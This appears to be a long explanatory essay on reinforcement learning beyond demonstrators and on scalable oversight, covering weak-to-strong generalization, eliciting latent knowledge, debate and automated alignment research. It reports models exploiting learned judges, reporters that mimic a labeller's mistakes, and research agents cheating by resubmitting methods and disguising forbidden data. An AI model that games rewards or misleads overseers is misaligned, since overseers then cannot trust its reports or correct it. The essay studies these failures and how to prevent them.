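In one comparison on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when given many attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate even if the model stops solving some problems. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

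| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 64% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding to what the model could do. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could introduce new patterns of reasoning, so in their experiments copying extended a model's range more than reinforcement learning did.

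Pass@k can overstate a model's ability when answers are easy to guess, as they are on the AIME. This is less of a problem for coding, where a random program is very unlikely to pass the tests.

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can add ability if developers choose the problems well. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that training a model on simpler sub-tasks it could already solve let it build complex chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training has nothing to reinforce when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, and argues that moving gradually from easier to harder problems can extend what a model can solve.

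Training could take a model past its demonstrators by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts, so no practical number of attempts would produce a full solution. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the whole problem 21% of the time.

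So the two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. The results of Yue and colleagues are good evidence that the training they examined mostly reinforced solutions the model could already produce. They are weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because a model that becomes reliable at small steps can start to solve problems where it previously had no successes to learn from.

### Evidence from open problems

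By late 2026, AI systems had gone beyond every available demonstrator on some checkable tasks, including open mathematical problems, which have no known solution for a model to copy. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

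The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, so nobody has to rely on an expert's opinion of it.

No human demonstrator had produced the result, but the agents may have had a human lead to follow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even without such a lead, a new proof can combine published methods, which would make it a case of skill generalization in the sense used earlier.

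These results also affect the argument about pass@k. When a program can recognize a correct proof, one success in 10,000 attempts solves the problem, so an ability that rarely shows up can still be very useful. But large numbers of attempts don't seem to explain everything. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 problems in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A single prompt can still start a long search, so this doesn't show how many ideas the model tried before one worked.

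The proofs show that a model can outperform the people whose work it learned from, but they don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining or the search itself.

### What demonstrations still contribute

Demonstrations can provide the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. AlphaGo Zero learned without demonstrations because even random play produces a winner, but random text will practically never contain a proof.

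Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts at a problem, it has a 0.16% chance of at least one success, so nearly all the computation is wasted. If a few demonstrations raise its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. The demonstrations don't have to be excellent for this purpose, since later training can improve on them.

Demonstrations can also make a model's reasoning easier to read. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the model it built for wider use, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate but easier to follow. Later, it fine-tuned the model again, using selected outputs from an earlier stage of training as demonstrations.

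### When results are hard to check

Reinforcement learning is harder to use when a program can't score the result. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability". AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn the outcome of each. A lawyer may not find out for years whether a memo gave good advice, and can't rerun the case to see whether different advice would have worked better.

One option is to use a measurable substitute for quality, as with judges trained on citations, but a model may then learn to score well on the substitute while quality falls. The other is to go back to a learned judge and accept the risk of over-optimization.

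DeepSeek avoided learned judges for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It did train a judge to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared. But it used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because the model began to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

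## Can people supervise work they could not do themselves?

People can supervise some work that they couldn't do themselves, because finding a flaw is often easier than producing something flawless. How much easier depends on the task, and training can erode the advantage. DeepSeek caught a model exploiting a learned judge, but a developer can do this only while somebody can still tell good answers from bad ones.

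*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted.

When reviewers cannot reliably tell whether work is right, their labels reward work that looks right. Suppose a model can write reports in two ways. Its careful reports are right 80% of the time, and reviewers approve 75% of them. Its polished reports are right 60% of the time, but reviewers approve 85% of them. Training on approval pushes the model towards polished reports, so the approval rate rises as accuracy falls. More labels from the same reviewers would make this shift more reliable.

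### Is checking easier than doing?

Someone who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still check a finished one. They only have to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. A wrong grid will fail at least one of those 27 checks, however clever the solver is. The same is true of computer-checked proofs, where a wrong proof will fail the check.

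The only way for a person to check a guess about the sex of a blog post's author is to do the task again, and people do it badly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a language model could reach 80%. Seeing the model's answer wouldn't help a person much, because the evidence consists of many small word choices.

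Most expert work is easy to check in some ways and hard to check in others. A lawyer can check every quotation in a memo but may not notice that it leaves out the best argument.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways that even a good check can fail. The check may pass a false claim even when the reviewer carries it out correctly, or the reviewer may carry it out incorrectly. If the check passes 5% of false claims and the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the rest, 14.5% of false claims are approved. That rate may be tolerable for a single claim, but a model that tries 20 different false claims has a 96% chance of getting at least one approved, and training will reinforce any that are.

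### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to study this problem before models had surpassed people at most tasks. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model was the supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
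3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. This gave the ceiling.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. The researchers measured it as the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

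In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was 42%. A high PGR can mean that the student had little to gain. A weaker student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 58% because training on correct labels brought it only to 63.7%.

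The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Training the student to trust its own confident answers, which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
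| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the answers without the verdicts, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last row matters most for expert labels, because a learned judge predicts people's preferences. Burns and colleagues didn't know why the method worked so much worse on preferences. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

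### The right idea or the supervisor's mistakes

The students improved on their supervisors even though training rewarded them for reproducing every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned something about the task in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. Even faulty labels may be enough to train the student to use that representation, while the supervisor's mistakes may not follow a pattern that the student can easily learn.

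The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, though larger students copied fewer mistakes. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors got better and then worse during their first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about five points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

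A smaller experiment shows how much the type of mistake matters. The researchers took a model's internal features for a set of science questions and built supervisors that used only some of them. The students used all the features, so they could reproduce any supervisor exactly. They barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set were much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

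A student can outgrow a supervisor's mistakes if it can't predict them, just as a vote among experts removes only their scattered slips.

The method that recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks makes the student less dependent on its supervisor. It trains the student towards a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat{f}$$

Here $f_w$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "true", and $\hat{f}$ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. The target is then $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 0.83, so training moves the student towards "true" even though the supervisor rated the statement as probably false. A confident student may also reinforce its own mistakes, and with small students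 the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder than their experiments suggest. First, large language models have had extensive practice at predicting people, whereas GPT-4 had none at predicting the mistakes of small models. Second, the pretraining text contained people doing similar tasks well, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. The image test partly addresses the second reason, because its students had never trained on labelled images.

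#### Later results

Later theoretical work clarifies when a student should outperform its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training for too long on weak labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. In a simple picture, the student can learn only sensible rules, one of which is correct, so moving from the supervisor's labels to the nearest sensible rule also brings it closer to the correct one. If the student can't learn the correct rule, disagreement may just mean that it has misunderstood the task.

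Other researchers try to improve the labels before training begins. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the supervisor's labels can be trusted. Burns and colleagues had tried a simple version, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards the model supplied itself. Models generalized when their reward and test performance rose together for a long time, while those whose reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorized the training problems. The best predictor of success was whether the model's reasoning steps supported its answers before reinforcement learning began. Models needed fine-tuning on explicit reasoning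 traces to generalize from weak rewards, so good demonstrations may be especially valuable when good labels are scarce.

### What is true or what the labeller would say

A model trained on perfectly accurate labels may still learn the wrong thing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each plan, and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the system has to represent what happened to the diamond, so the developers train an extra part, called the *reporter*, to answer questions about the diamond.

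The reporter could learn either of two rules. A *direct translator* puts the system's inferences about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

| What happens | Label | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
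| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake, which the labeller can't detect | Yes, if anyone labels it | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same loss, so adding more such cases can't separate them. If a case like the third gets into the data with a wrong label, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it predicts the labeller's mistake.

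The same ambiguity affects ordinary expert labels. A model trained on maintainers' verdicts could learn to predict whether a fix works or whether a maintainer would think it works. Testing it on fixes where the maintainers' verdicts were right can't show which it has learned, because both predictions would be the same.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest model, in the paper's sense, reports what it believes, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

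The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that a human simulator is likely. Which reporter a model learns may depend on which is simpler for it. A translator has to match the model's concepts to human ones, while a simulator has to predict human reasoning, which language models already learn to do in training. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining the model's internal activity.

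The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical video. In one situation the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what really happened. But a reporter could also pass by responding to another hidden difference between the two, such as whether the thief wore gloves.

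### Training on easy cases

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to label only cases that people can judge reliably and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, then testing them on puzzles of all difficulty levels.

Models fine-tuned only on puzzles with difficulty ratings below 900 or 1200 often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than models with no fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

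Results on language tasks were more encouraging. Large models trained on only the easiest 30% or 50% of examples did well on the rest. But the difficulty estimates came from GPT-4 and were imperfect, so the training data may have included some hard examples.

Christiano and colleagues object that the two reporters agree on exactly the easy cases. Better accuracy on moderately harder cases doesn't settle the matter, because researchers can score only the cases whose answers they know.

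### Debate

In a debate, two models argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that if one model's argument is wrong, the other can show the flaw to a judge who could not have found it alone.

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many for a judge to check. But if the conclusion is wrong because one claim at the bottom is false, a critic can point to the faulty branch at each level, so the judge follows six steps and checks one claim. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the theoretical result that inspired this approach. With perfect play, a judge limited to a reasonable number of steps can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need limited memory but may take a very long time to solve directly.

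Real debaters don't play perfectly. An honest critic may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty claim among a million, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to hide that claim. Theorists have proposed versions of debate that reduce this problem under certain conditions.

#### Training with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that debate can improve training. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that could solve only 67% of the test problems itself. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, it also read a critic's argument against the solution. One model played both solver and critic, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

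| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between a model trained with the judge alone and one trained with correct answers. This figure isn't comparable with PGR, which starts from the judge's own ability. Later in training, the model trained with the judge alone kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. This stability may be worth more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which might account for some of the delay before the judge became unreliable.

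Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, these grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. A similar study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

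#### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

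Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply a group of only about 92 people. The margin of error is about ten points, so the final score isn't clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have corrected mistaken beliefs more than it produced reliable judges. Weighted voting across several people's verdicts did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

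Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with models can't assume that debate will help the models in the same way.

### Critiques and smaller pieces

Much of debate's benefit may come from a single critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Removing the later rounds of argument didn't change the results.

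Where critiques helped, they mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. On programming problems, for example, a critic could supply an input that made the code fail, and the judge could follow what happened.

Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two pairs where critiques did not help, judges did much less checking once they had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

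The main objection to model-written critiques is that a critic can invent flaws. Earlier research reviewed by Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped people notice problems in summaries and code, but critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticize. Developers can measure whether a critic is better than the judge only on tasks with known answers, and must then assume the result holds on other tasks.

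#### Splitting up the work

Another approach splits a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes *recursive reward modelling*, in which learned judges help supervise other learned judges in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human verdicts. A person might use one model to check a report's sources and another to check its calculations, then use both results to judge the report.

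The best evidence for working in small pieces comes from marking the steps of mathematical solutions. In the comparison of step judges described earlier, the one trained on human marks was best at finding the first error. But a mathematical solution already comes in steps, most of which a reader can check separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that open-ended work often has no such step marks, and says it is too early to rank step marking, recursive reward modelling and debate for that kind of work.

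Small errors in judging the parts can add up, just as errors do over the steps of a long task, and some faults don't appear in any single part. A reviewer who saw the online shop's pages one at a time would approve the fix that put a separate check on each page, because the weakness of that fix is visible only in the whole program.

### Training without labels

If human labels are worse than what a model already knows, a developer could try leaving them out. Wen and colleagues developed a method that has a pretrained model label a set of examples itself, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It searches for labels that make sense together. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

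$$\mathcal{P} = \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples})$$

Suppose nine solutions to school mathematics problems are labeled, the correct ones "true" and the faulty ones "false". A model that recognizes the pattern can confidently predict the label of a tenth, which it couldn't do if the nine labels were random. Labels would also be easy to predict if every solution were marked "true", so the method penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as true.

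The search starts with about eight random labels and is never given the correct ones. It then adds or changes one label at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the overall score improves.

| Task | Accuracy without human labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
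| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

In the first three rows, the reference labels were correct answers, and the method came close to matching them. The blog result is the most relevant here, because the model far exceeded the human annotators' 60%. In the last row, each reference label came from one person, while the test used the majority verdict of four. Beating the reference labels therefore shows that the method removed some of the noise in individual judgments, not that it judged better than people in general.

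Wen and colleagues also used the method to build a learned judge for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with a judge built on Anthropic's human labels. It did better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

The method can only bring out ideas that already come naturally to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference and did no better than chance. A maintainer's unusual but sensible standards could be just as hard for a model to discover without examples.

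Labels can also be consistent with one another without being true. Labels that match what most people would say are consistent, and a model trained on human text can predict them well, so this method doesn't remove the human simulator problem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for both the successes and the failures. Methods of this kind work when the pretrained model's predictions already closely approximate the process that produced the data.

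### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems can also help search for better training methods. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training. Anthropic reports that nine agents raised the PGR on a chat dataset to 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Measuring PGR requires correct labels, so the agents had a reliable score to improve.

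In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, saw its score on several benchmarks and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

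For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

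The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. Each agent result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was probably luck. But the improvements were real, since the best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they mostly held up in longer simulated conversations. An agent costs about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so trying 150 methods is an advantage developers can use in practice.

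All of this relied on benchmarks people had already built. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one benchmark didn't produce gains elsewhere, so they used three to five for each problem and kept another hidden. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score. In others, the agent disguised forbidden training data. The researchers could detect this because they had written rules, access to the code and a score to check.

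There is no benchmark of this kind for problems such as whether a model reports everything it knows. People would have to judge an agent's solution from its arguments, and the experienced researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which of two research proposals was better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could therefore convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. An agent that produces hundreds of arguments will produce some that are wrong but persuasive, and its reviewers are likely to accept them.
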